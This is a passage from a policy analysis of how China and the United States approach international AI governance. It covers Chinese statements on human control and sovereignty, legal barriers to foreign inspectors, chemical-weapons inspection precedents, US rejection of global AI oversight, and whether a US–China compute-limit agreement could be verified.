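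Xi opened the conference the next day and called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", so that AI "is always under human control", according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He had listed the same three measures of monitoring, warning and emergency response in April 2025, at a Politburo study session on China's own AI development. Chinese leaders reuse fixed phrases on purpose, so he was most likely recommending China's domestic arrangements to other countries.

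In the same passage Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a standard Chinese complaint about American chip controls.

The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting* (Jiemian, 2026), a summary from the Chinese hosts, goes into more detail than Xi did. It urges "global leading AI enterprises" to be prudent in their research, put guardrails on language models and deploy frontier models safely. It is the first document in the series to single out frontier developers, and most of the leading ones are American. It says AI agents, meaning systems that act on their own, need clear limits and "mechanisms for behavior tracing and risk alert". It also calls for crisis management mechanisms "on a global scale", but in a passage about terrorists and criminal gangs, not laboratory accidents.

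### What changed between 2023 and 2026

| Text | Testing | What someone should trace | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | A system "based on AI risk levels" | AI technologies in general | AI "always remains under human control" |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | The same, by "national conditions" | AI technologies in general | "Human decision-making and supervision" |
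| Safety framework, September 2024 | "Evaluation, monitoring, and reinforcement activities" | The end use of AI systems | A future risk that AI may "seize control" |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | A "risk testing and evaluation system" | AI services | Only "controllability" |
| Second framework, September 2025 | An "AI safety assessment system" | AI-generated content | Final decisions stay with people; circuit breakers |
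| Chair's Statement, July 2026 | No mention | The behaviour of AI agents | AI "always remains under human control" |

China's language on human control became more concrete for a while. In 2023 it was one clause addressed to developers, and by September 2025 it also mentioned an emergency switch. Xi raised human control himself in 2026. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier…* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank in Washington, argues that his remarks deserved more attention than they got and were a sign that Beijing might discuss the risk of losing control of AI.

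"Control" has more than one meaning in Chinese policy, however. The think tank cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has found many different Chinese definitions of "loss of control". Sheehan and Singer write that AI escaping human control would also escape the Party's control. Chinese bank regulators used the phrase "secure and controllable" in 2014 for rules that would have made foreign suppliers hand over their source code, and suspended the rules the next year after American protests. In that case, "controllable" involved Beijing checking foreign companies' technology.

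Every text up to 2025 calls for testing or evaluation, but the two later texts, Xi's speech and the Chair's Statement, do not. They call instead for monitoring, warnings and emergency response. This does not show that China decided against testing, because Xi may have been using his newer standard wording, and a summary of a speech leaves things out. A Chinese proposal for joint testing also surfaced before the US–China talks that September, though not in this series of texts.

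### Do these texts open a door to verification?

Most of the language on testing and oversight in China's initiatives is about domestic regulation. The best argument that it still matters for verifying international agreements is that international checks usually begin with records governments collect from their own industries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member's national authority gathers data from chemical companies, and international inspectors compare the plants with what that authority declares. If Chinese regulators register large AI systems, grade their risks and make companies log what their agents do, China will have records to declare. Without them, it would have little to show anyone, even if it were willing.

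On this view the remaining steps are already in the texts, at least in outline. Chinese drafters have endorsed sharing information about threats, sharing test methods and recognising each other's assessments. Beijing has favoured discussing an international institution since 2023, and none of the passages on testing rules out inspections. There is even a small procedural hint. When China circulated the Initiative at the UN, the heading of the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) listed the Biological Weapons Convention among its agenda items, so somebody in the Chinese mission had thought about AI alongside arms control. (Choosing an agenda item commits a government to nothing, of course.)

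The Biological Weapons Convention also supplies one of the better arguments on the other side. China has called for years for a binding protocol to verify that convention, so its diplomats know how to ask for verification. Yet in three years of writing about AI governance, they did not use that language in the Initiative or the Action Plan, the two texts that set out Beijing's global proposals.

The passages about other countries mostly promise developing countries training, infrastructure, open-source models and a voice in making the rules. Where the texts discuss American policy, they object to it. Several also insist on national sovereignty, which makes uninvited inspections hard to imagine. No passage on testing identifies a foreign recipient for the results, and a verifier would need at least to receive them.

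The second case is stronger. The first shows that China is building some of what verification would require and could share test methods without changing its published positions much, but it doesn't show that China has offered to let anyone check. Most of the language supports the domestic reading. The Shanghai Declaration's sharing of practices, the Action Plan's mutual recognition and WAICO's functions support the reading about common standards, which at best points towards level 3. None of the language supports the reading about checks on a state.

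On 23 October 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told two American visitors near Beijing that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This came closer to addressing Washington directly than the earlier texts, none of which made the United States a partner in writing the rules. But the two countries could apply the same standards while each checked only its own companies.

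## What does China's insistence on sovereignty rule out?

Common standards that each country enforces at home would fit cyber sovereignty, the Chinese doctrine that each state alone governs the networks, data and technology on its territory. The Chinese government promotes this doctrine but has also let international inspectors into the country's chemical plants hundreds of times. The doctrine therefore can't rule out every kind of foreign check, although foreign readers often think it does.

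### What Beijing means by cyber sovereignty

In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), China's State Council Information Office describes cyber sovereignty as the UN Charter's principle of sovereign equality applied to cyberspace. It says a state has jurisdiction over the "information and communications infrastructure, resources, data, and relevant activities" on its territory, and may protect its important data from interference and theft. That description would cover data centres, training records and the work of AI developers, although the passage is about the internet.

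Beijing developed the doctrine over more than a decade. In 2011 China, Russia and other states sent the UN General Assembly a draft code of conduct for information security, and the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security bloc, submitted a new version in 2015. That December Beijing put respect for cyber sovereignty first among four principles for reforming internet governance. It published a strategy for cooperation in cyberspace in 2017 and a position paper on international rules in 2021. The 2020 Global Initiative on Data Security is the most relevant text for verification. In it, China asked states not to use companies or individuals to obtain data stored in another country without that country's permission, which a treaty could give.

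### Sovereignty in the AI texts

In the sovereignty clause of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks countries to respect each other's sovereignty and to obey local law wherever they supply AI. Under this rule for suppliers, an American company offering a chatbot in China would have to follow Chinese law on what the chatbot may tell people. The next sentence opposes using AI to spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' internal affairs. Both sentences reflect Beijing's worry about foreign influence on Chinese society, and neither covers inspectors.

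Another clause, more important for a treaty, gives all countries equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their "size, strength, or social system". Chinese negotiators could cite it against a cap on training that kept countries in their current AI ranking, or against a scheme in which some members send inspectors and others only receive them.

China's UN ambassador made similar points three months before the Initiative. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang Jun (2023) told the Security Council that each country should be able to build an AI governance system that suits its own conditions. He accused "a certain developed country" of obstructing others' technology to keep its hegemony. He also called for stronger evaluation of AI throughout its life and for a human ability to "press the stop button", so he didn't use sovereignty as an argument against testing.

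Foreign Minister Wang Yi combined the two ideas again in a September 2024 speech at the UN, translated by Geopolitechs. He opposed "imposing governance standards based on a single set of values" and offered to share best practices in testing, evaluation and certification. That December, Zhang Jun's successor, Fu Cong, argued that a few countries should not decide how the world governs AI, according to Minlu Zhang's *AI is not a cake for a small group of people* (2024). A year after Wang's speech, at the launch of the UN's new dialogue on AI governance, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu put sovereign equality first among his principles and warned against making AI "an instrument of hegemony" (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025).

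By then Xi had extended the idea to international affairs as a whole. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025) calls sovereign equality "the foremost premise of global governance", says countries' domestic affairs should be "free from external interference", and lists AI among the areas that most urgently need rules. The State Council Information Office's *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026) repeats the principle and adds a complaint about "long-arm jurisdiction", the usual Chinese term for American laws that reach people and companies abroad. Neither document takes a position on inspecting AI facilities, so both are at level 1 on the six-step scale.

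Wang applied the principle to the United States after Xi's state visit in September 2026. The two leaders had agreed to build a relationship on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports how he explained these terms. Respect, he said, means respecting the other country's sovereignty and territorial integrity, its choice of social system and development path, and its core interests and major concerns. Reciprocity means that the two countries are equal in sovereignty and neither stands above the other.

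In arms control, "reciprocity" means that each side gives the other as much access as it gets. Wang used the word to mean equal status. Mutual inspections would fit both meanings, because they treat both sides alike, but equal status alone would not oblige China to open any building to inspectors. Wang also reported the leaders' view that on AI the two countries should draw on their strengths "rather than guard against each other". This was a discouraging sign for verification, which is a way of guarding against the other side.

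### Checks that Beijing refuses and checks it accepts

China's doctrine of sovereignty clearly forbids checks that one state imposes on another. A US law that forced a Chinese cloud company to hand over its computing logs would breach it, as would American agents inspecting a data centre in Guizhou without China's consent. An inspection under a treaty is different, because the power to sign treaties is part of sovereignty. The Permanent Court of International Justice made this point in 1923, when it rejected Germany's argument that a treaty obligation to let ships through the Kiel Canal infringed its sovereignty.

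Pressure can blur the difference between an inspection a country agrees to and one imposed on it. In 1993 the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and the ship spent weeks at sea unable to dock. China protested, then agreed to a search in a Saudi port by Saudi and Chinese officials, with American experts advising the Saudis. They found none of the chemicals, but the United States refused to apologise.

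China's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention is much better. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 on-site inspections, more than any other member, including 508 at civilian industrial sites, according to the State Council Information Office. That is about 25 a year since the convention took effect in 1997. The inspectors work for an international organisation in which China has a vote, and they apply the same rules to every member.

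The same white paper lists other kinds of verification that Beijing supports. China hosts certified monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban treaty and has taken part in its inspection activities. It also backs an "internationally verifiable" ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. These last two positions commit China to little for now, because neither agreement is close to completion. The chemical inspections are better evidence of what China will accept, since they took place in working factories with trade secrets to protect.

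The paper's annex also lists China's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China doesn't have to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. It offers a list of civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. China could offer a list of data centres in the same way, but inspectors would learn nothing about data centres left off the list.

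China takes a very different line on its own nuclear weapons. The white paper says that each state should practise transparency "voluntarily in accordance with their national conditions", and that "transparency in intentions and policies" has the most practical value at present. In other words, China will explain what its weapons are for but won't show how many it has. It wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep, verifiable cuts before it joins the negotiations. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, a commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Rust (2025) writes that more detailed transparency was never likely. Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reports the Pentagon's view that Beijing shows "no appetite" for arms control talks.

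AI could follow either precedent, but it looks more like the nuclear one, because the other party that matters most is the United States, which is ahead, and there is no neutral inspectorate. The white paper's passage on military AI also suggests this. It calls for human control of weapons, a consensus-based international framework and a "quality control system", but it doesn't mention verification, a word the paper uses freely about chemicals and fissile material. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, also called for human control and a consensus-based framework at the UN in June 2026, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

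Omitting verification doesn't necessarily mean that China rejects it, though. The white paper's space chapter promotes a Chinese-Russian draft treaty against weapons in orbit that left verification to a possible later protocol. Beijing may prefer to settle the rules first and negotiate how to check them afterwards.

### What the law would do to an inspector

If the two governments signed the hypothetical limit of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors who reached a Chinese data centre before Chinese law had changed would face legal obstacles almost immediately.

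Article 3 of China's Data Security Law covers any record "in electronic or other form", so even a handwritten list of chip serial numbers counts as data. Article 21 requires ministries and regions to draw up catalogues of "important data", according to *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project. Article 21 also creates a class of "core" data, under stricter rules, for matters such as national security and the "lifelines of the national economy". Chinese officials could easily place the records of a frontier training run in either class.

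If the inspectors wanted to take those records out of China, Article 31 would apply. It puts exports of important data under special rules, which the CAC and other departments write for most companies. Article 24 allows a national security review of any data handling that may affect national security, and the reviewers' decision is final.

Article 36 is the best-known barrier. It prohibits any organisation or person in China from giving data stored there to a foreign "justice or law enforcement" body without official approval. In serious cases, a company that does so can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) under Article 48 and may lose its business licence. The ban would cover giving data to an American export control agent, but probably not to an inspector from an international organisation, who enforces no country's law.

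Interviews would be riskier for the engineers. The State Secrets Law protects classified matters in "science and technology", a category listed in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2010). Legislators kept that category when they revised the law in 2024. The revised Article 8 requires every organisation to appoint someone to protect state secrets, even if it is unlikely to hold any. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that this includes private and foreign-invested companies.

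Engineers could also get into legal trouble over information that isn't a state secret. According to the German law firm GvW (2026), Article 4(3) of the Anti-Espionage Law extends to other documents and data "related to national security and interests". An engineer who was asked how many chips a training run used could not be sure that answering was legal.

Two State Council decrees from April 2026 affect anyone who tries to trace chips through suppliers, but lawyers disagree about how far the decrees go. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) warns that Article 13 of Decree 834 restricts foreign entities' supply-chain investigations in China, and that even routine questionnaires and site visits may attract scrutiny. White & Case's *China issues new supply chain security regulations* and GvW point out that the article applies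 only to investigations that break some other Chinese law. GvW adds that China's many broad laws on information make this condition easy to meet.

The other decree, number 835, targets people who "promote or participate in implementing" foreign jurisdiction that Beijing considers improper. A foreign chip maker might fall under both decrees if it audited its Chinese customers to comply with American export rules.

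Beijing could remove most of these barriers. Article 36 itself requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined, or on the basis of "equality and reciprocity". The government wrote domestic regulations to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and factories had to let inspectors in. An AI treaty would need similar regulations. Until Beijing writes them, the existing laws mainly stop foreign investigators who arrive without an agreement and Chinese companies that might otherwise cooperate on their own.

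### The Chinese case, and the main reply

China objects to foreign inspection first on grounds of equality. Its officials see the United States as a country that enforces rules on others and exempts itself, which is why they complain about long-arm jurisdiction. On this view, an inspection in Hangzhou is acceptable only if there is also one in San Francisco.

Beijing also fears spying. The 2025 white paper says China has "long been subjected to foreign cyber infiltration, espionage, and attacks", and in July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its chips. There is a precedent for spying through inspections, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather information. An inspector who tours a data centre to count its chips also learns how its network is laid out, which would help someone break into it.

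Chinese officials have another argument against counting chips, but they have reason not to make it publicly because it would mean admitting weakness. A count would show how far China lags in computing power and how well its own chips are replacing American ones. It would also show how many restricted American chips had arrived despite export controls. BIS, the American agency that runs those controls, could use that information to close the routes by which the chips came, so China would be helping the United States enforce the controls that Beijing most wants removed.

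The main reply is that China has already accepted these kinds of risk in chemical inspections. Mutual inspections would meet the demand for equality, and international inspectors under managed access would reduce the danger of spying. China accepted 508 inspections of civilian industry on roughly those terms, which suggests that it objects to one-sided inspection.

But an AI laboratory has more to lose from inspection than a chemical plant does. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the whole product, whereas someone who had seen a chemical reactor would still have to build one. Inspectors could avoid the weights and rely on power meters and chip counts, as some verification proposals suggest. That would ease the fear of theft, but a chip count would expose China's shortage of computing power and any smuggled chips. A treaty could forbid governments to use inspection findings for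 export control, though Washington seems unlikely to agree to ignore evidence of smuggling.

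## Why does the United States reject international oversight of AI?

American officials also appeal to sovereignty, mostly against the United Nations, while Chinese officials use the idea mostly against the United States. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration has opposed giving any international body authority over AI. It has said so in speeches in Paris, New York and New Delhi, in its national AI strategy, and in a set of principles that it persuaded the G20 to endorse.

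These texts argue mainly against international rules. They say much less about whether foreigners may examine what American AI companies do, and none plainly rules out an agreement in which the United States and one other government check each other.

### Innovation, sovereignty, China and the lead

Vice President JD Vance set the tone in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley summit. Nover reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) that Vance had come to talk about opportunity, not AI safety. In The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, he says that nobody will win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". VOA, the US government's broadcaster, quotes his warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it’s taking off". He also suspected that big companies ask for safety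 rules to keep smaller competitors out.

Vance wanted international rules that would encourage AI and not strangle it. Much of his complaint was about European laws that American companies have to follow when they sell in Europe. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) describes a three-way rift over AI's future.

The United States then refused to sign the summit's closing statement, as Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters. About 60 countries, including China, signed the statement, which called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe. It included no inspections, reporting duties or means of enforcement, so Washington was rejecting an agenda rather than a system of checks. Britain didn't sign either, partly because it thought the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance, nearly the opposite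 of the American complaint.

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. According to the transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he said he trusted free citizens, independent nations and cooperation between statesmen. He argued that heavy regulation concentrates power and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest".

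This argument is a serious one against a world body that could license or forbid AI training, because that body would hold enormous power. It applies much less to a body that only counts chips and reports what it finds. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects reactors without deciding who may build them.

Earlier in the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, had told the Council that countries may not trust each other, so they need to be able to verify any agreement on AI. He said people were working on the necessary software and hardware. Kratsios thanked him for his briefing but did not respond to his point about verification.

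Kratsios gave his fullest explanation in New Delhi in February 2026. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he said fear had held back for decades, and complained that the UN's dialogue on AI kept up an "atmosphere of fear". Kratsios also argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts out developing countries. He said AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. He dropped the qualification about centralised control and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

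He told his audience not to join international efforts that are "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Taken literally, this rules out a global inspectorate, which would be symbolic if it couldn't check anything and would limit what governments can decide alone if it could. However, governments often consent to such limits in arms control treaties. Under New START, the United States let Russian inspectors visit its nuclear bases because it wanted to inspect Russia's.

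The State Department has been a little more flexible. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, said the White House had strong doubts about "supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The administration had not yet decided how far to go. If governments told each other about such attacks, they would reach level 2 on the six-step scale, sharing news about incidents. Helberg was talking about "partners", though, which probably didn't include China.

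The administration's third worry is that China will shape the rules. The international chapter of its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, supports "likeminded nations working together" but says too many international efforts promote burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. It adds that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan aims to counter Chinese influence in international bodies and tells American diplomats to argue there for rules that favour innovation.

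*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the Action Plan would have the United States compete for influence in international bodies, whereas Kratsios wanted to minimise their role when he spoke at the Security Council. His approach works only if those bodies stay weak without the United States. According to CSIS, Beijing sees UN governance as a chance to reduce the American lead and gain soft power, especially as the Americans withdraw. China has since founded its own AI organisation, WAICO, and no Americans take part in discussing its standards.

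The administration wants the United States to lead in AI. The Action Plan describes AI as a race and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. The plan aims to get allies to adopt American chips and models and to stop adversaries from free-riding on American investment, with measures that include tighter chip controls. In Paris, Vance accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and promised that the administration would block them "full stop" (quoted in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

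Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can’t pause. You can’t, because the Chinese won’t pause." His objection would disappear if the United States could confirm that China had paused, which is the sort of confirmation verification is meant to provide. According to the Center for American Progress, Chinese cooperation might change the American calculation, or Washington might want to keep going anyway.

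### Objections to rules and objections to checks

The reasons bear differently on an agreement that two governments write and check themselves, with no international body involved.

| Reason | What it is an objection to | Would it count against a verified US–China agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation slows innovation | Rules | Yes, if the agreement limited what companies could build |
| International bodies centralise power | Rules and checks, when a global body is in charge | Hardly, if the two governments did the checking themselves |
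| China will shape the rules | Rules written by many countries | Partly, though Washington could refuse any wording it disliked |
| Fears of catastrophe are exaggerated | Rules meant to prevent one | Yes, because there would be little reason to negotiate |
| America must keep its lead and protect its technology | Limits on the leader, and checks that could leak secrets | Yes |

The last reason is the strongest one for refusing inspectors. China also fears that inspectors would spy, but the country furthest ahead has the most to lose from spying. American officials cite theft as a reason to guard technology, but in these texts they don't take the obvious next step of applying that argument to inspections.

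By contrast, the innovation argument gives little reason to oppose verification. Suppose the two countries agreed to the hypothetical limit of 10²⁶ operations per training run. A company that wanted to exceed the limit would lose time and money because of it, but would lose very little from having its power meter read. An official who cared only about innovation should therefore object much more to the limit than to the meter readings.

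But objecting to rules is enough to prevent verification, since without rules there is nothing to verify. The administration has mostly argued against the rules themselves, so it hasn't had to say in multilateral meetings what kind of inspection it could accept.

The United States does not object to all checks on AI companies. The day after Helberg spoke, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the federal government review models for cybersecurity and national security risks before release. Participation is voluntary. The administration evidently thinks some models need outside examination, but wants the US government to do it.

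### The UN panel and the Carolina Principles

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on existing research. They can't enter a laboratory or demand a company's test results.

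When the UN General Assembly voted on appointing the experts on its artificial intelligence panel in February 2026, the American representative asked for a recorded vote and registered a "strong objection", made "with sovereignty in mind". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, she called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, Newsday reported, and so did China, which asked the panel to make capacity-building in poorer countries a core issue.

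This vote is good evidence that the American objection goes well beyond inspections, since a yearly literature review takes no decision away from any government. The best argument for the American position is that such reports tend to become the basis for later rules, as the UN climate panel's reports have in climate negotiations. Kratsios had already grouped "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" as ideological fixations. Still, if the two countries ever negotiated limits, they would need some shared account of the dangers, and Washington has voted against one of the few places where Chinese and American scientists might write it.

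The administration did much better at the G20, whose ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in early September 2026. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) cites Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that all the member nations endorsed an American proposal. The text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), isn't binding and is less specific than the headlines suggested. It never mentions AI, only "emerging technologies". The Star reports that it calls on governments to avoid creating new AI regulators, but the text only states a preference for existing ones. It recommends applying existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and limiting new regulation to novel problems that existing law can't handle.

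The Center for American Progress suggests that this exception leaves room for rules about losing control of AI. A drug regulator can judge a medical chatbot, and a bank regulator can judge a lending model, but no existing agency obviously covers a system that escapes its developer's control.

The principles call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". China endorsed this phrase, which resembles the language its own diplomats use. The two governments agree more easily that each should regulate its own companies than on almost anything else about AI. This shared position makes it harder to ask either government for access to its companies.

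The G20 text supports testing in "regulatory sandboxes", where companies try out products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Each country would run its own sandboxes, and their purpose is to get products to market. International cooperation is voluntary and includes sharing good practice and promoting common standards. No clause lets one government check another's claims, so the principles are at level 1. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) notes that the members still differ widely on oversight and safety. Their leaders were due to take up the principles at a summit in Florida in December.

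Three weeks after Chapel Hill, Trump made the same case to the UN General Assembly in much stronger language. He called international supervision of AI a "globalist scheme", according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). He also likened AI safety advocates' warnings to warnings about climate change and promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). In the same speech, he announced that the government would now call AI "super intelligence".

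### AI as the inspector

A year earlier, Trump had proposed an international verification system in the same hall. On 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios spoke to the Security Council, Trump announced that the United States would take the lead in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN would play "a constructive role".

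This was surprising because the United States had refused in 2001, after years of negotiation, to support a verification text for the convention, and had said little clearly about verification since. Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel argued in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, that it was a meaningful shift even though AI could not solve the convention's problems by itself.

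But Trump gave no details. He spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on The Trench, a blog about biological and chemical weapons. Neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. In December, when the convention's members met in Geneva to discuss strengthening it, the United States submitted no paper on the idea.

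The United States held a lunchtime event instead. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" as the first topic for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that AI could help governments fill in the yearly reports that the convention asks of them, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said that it could "possibly" support verification later. The Trench reports, with disappointment, that the speakers sidestepped questions about how anyone would keep confidence in AI-assisted verification.

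CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025), an independent report from the same meeting, found many aspects unresolved but took DiNanno's presence as a sign of high-level interest. According to UNODA, the State Department held another event, on AI and industry, in February 2026. By August the members had agreed on almost all of a passage about what future verification talks might cover. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) describes negotiations on five groups of issues, and the American AI system isn't among them. The last session was due to open on 7 December 2026.

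Even if Trump's proposed system worked, it would be a poor precedent for checking AI, because it would use AI to examine biological laboratories. For example, a program could read shipping records, scientific papers and satellite images, and flag a vaccine factory that has bought far more fermentation equipment than its sales would explain. Nobody would have to look inside an American AI company, and the company might even profit by selling the program. An AI agreement, by contrast, would put the company's own chips, training runs and models under examination.

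Software also can't give inspectors a right of entry. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* says the system can't create a verification regime that the convention's members haven't agreed to. If the program flagged the vaccine factory, the host government could refuse a visit. Even inspectors who got inside might not be able to settle the matter because, as Fluegel explains, the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon, much as the same data centre can serve customers or train a forbidden model.

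The proposal could lead to foreign scrutiny of American AI in one way. Trump wanted a system "that everyone can trust". If an American company built it and it flagged six laboratories in China and none in the United States, China would ask who had chosen the training data and whether the developers had taught it to overlook American sites. To answer convincingly, the United States would have to let Chinese experts test the system, perhaps on cases where both sides already knew the truth. That would be level 4, an exchange of test results on a named AI system. DiNanno is not reported to have gone that far, and the system would probably be specialised and much less sensitive than the newest frontier model.

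### Two appeals in November 2026

On 9 November 2026 France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It commits its signatories to outside testing "where appropriate" and to warning each other of serious incidents, but sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Six countries signed, but the United States and China did not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, three of the American companies that an international agreement would cover, also signed. The words "where appropriate" make this a weak commitment, but because these companies have accepted outside testing in principle, American officials can't easily claim that the industry regards all of it as intolerable.

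Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Trump had in effect already given his response in his September speech. Only days before Guterres's appeal, at a meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, so it could welcome a framework more easily than Washington. Beijing would probably find independent oversight harder to accept, because its proposals have so far left each government to supervise its own companies.

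## Do US officials think an AI agreement with China could be checked?

American objections to global bodies hardly apply to an agreement between two governments, but US officials have other reasons to doubt that an agreement with China would work. They usually give these reasons in a sentence or two, in interviews or at public events, and rarely mention verification.

If Washington proposed a limit of 10²⁶ operations per training run, China might refuse to sign, or it might sign and then secretly train a larger model. The United States might be unable to detect the violation. China might also respect the limit and still catch up with American companies while the limit held them back. Officials often treat these four worries as one, but only the worry about detecting violations concerns verification. Better inspections would not persuade a government to sign or protect the American lead under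 a limit that both sides kept.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The fullest published wording, from the Center for American Progress, is two short sentences that don't mention an agreement. The next day, Bessent's warnings also included the claim that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026).

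Vice President Vance had raised the same problem more tentatively in May 2025. Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, asked him whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, made a similar argument at a Senate hearing in May 2023, rejecting a pause partly because America's adversaries were moving ahead.

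All three men were describing one country stopping first and hoping its rival would follow. Under an agreement, neither country would have to stop until the other did.

Bessent may still be right about China. Six days after his remark, the Chinese Foreign Ministry pushed back against American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. But that doesn't show China would refuse an offer from the US government, and there is no public sign that Washington had made one. The Center for American Progress urged the US delegation to ask China directly, at the talks later that month, whether it was open to ways of pacing AI development.

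### Trust and theft

In May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, the news site Semafor quoted three senators on the administration's plan for AI talks with China. Blumenthal wasn't sure that China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported a dialogue that would lead to "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was not opposed but wanted more detail. None of them discussed how the United States would check that China was keeping to a deal.

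Blumenthal came closest to saying that China would sign an agreement and then break it. But he was worried about theft, which could happen even if China kept to every limit in the agreement.

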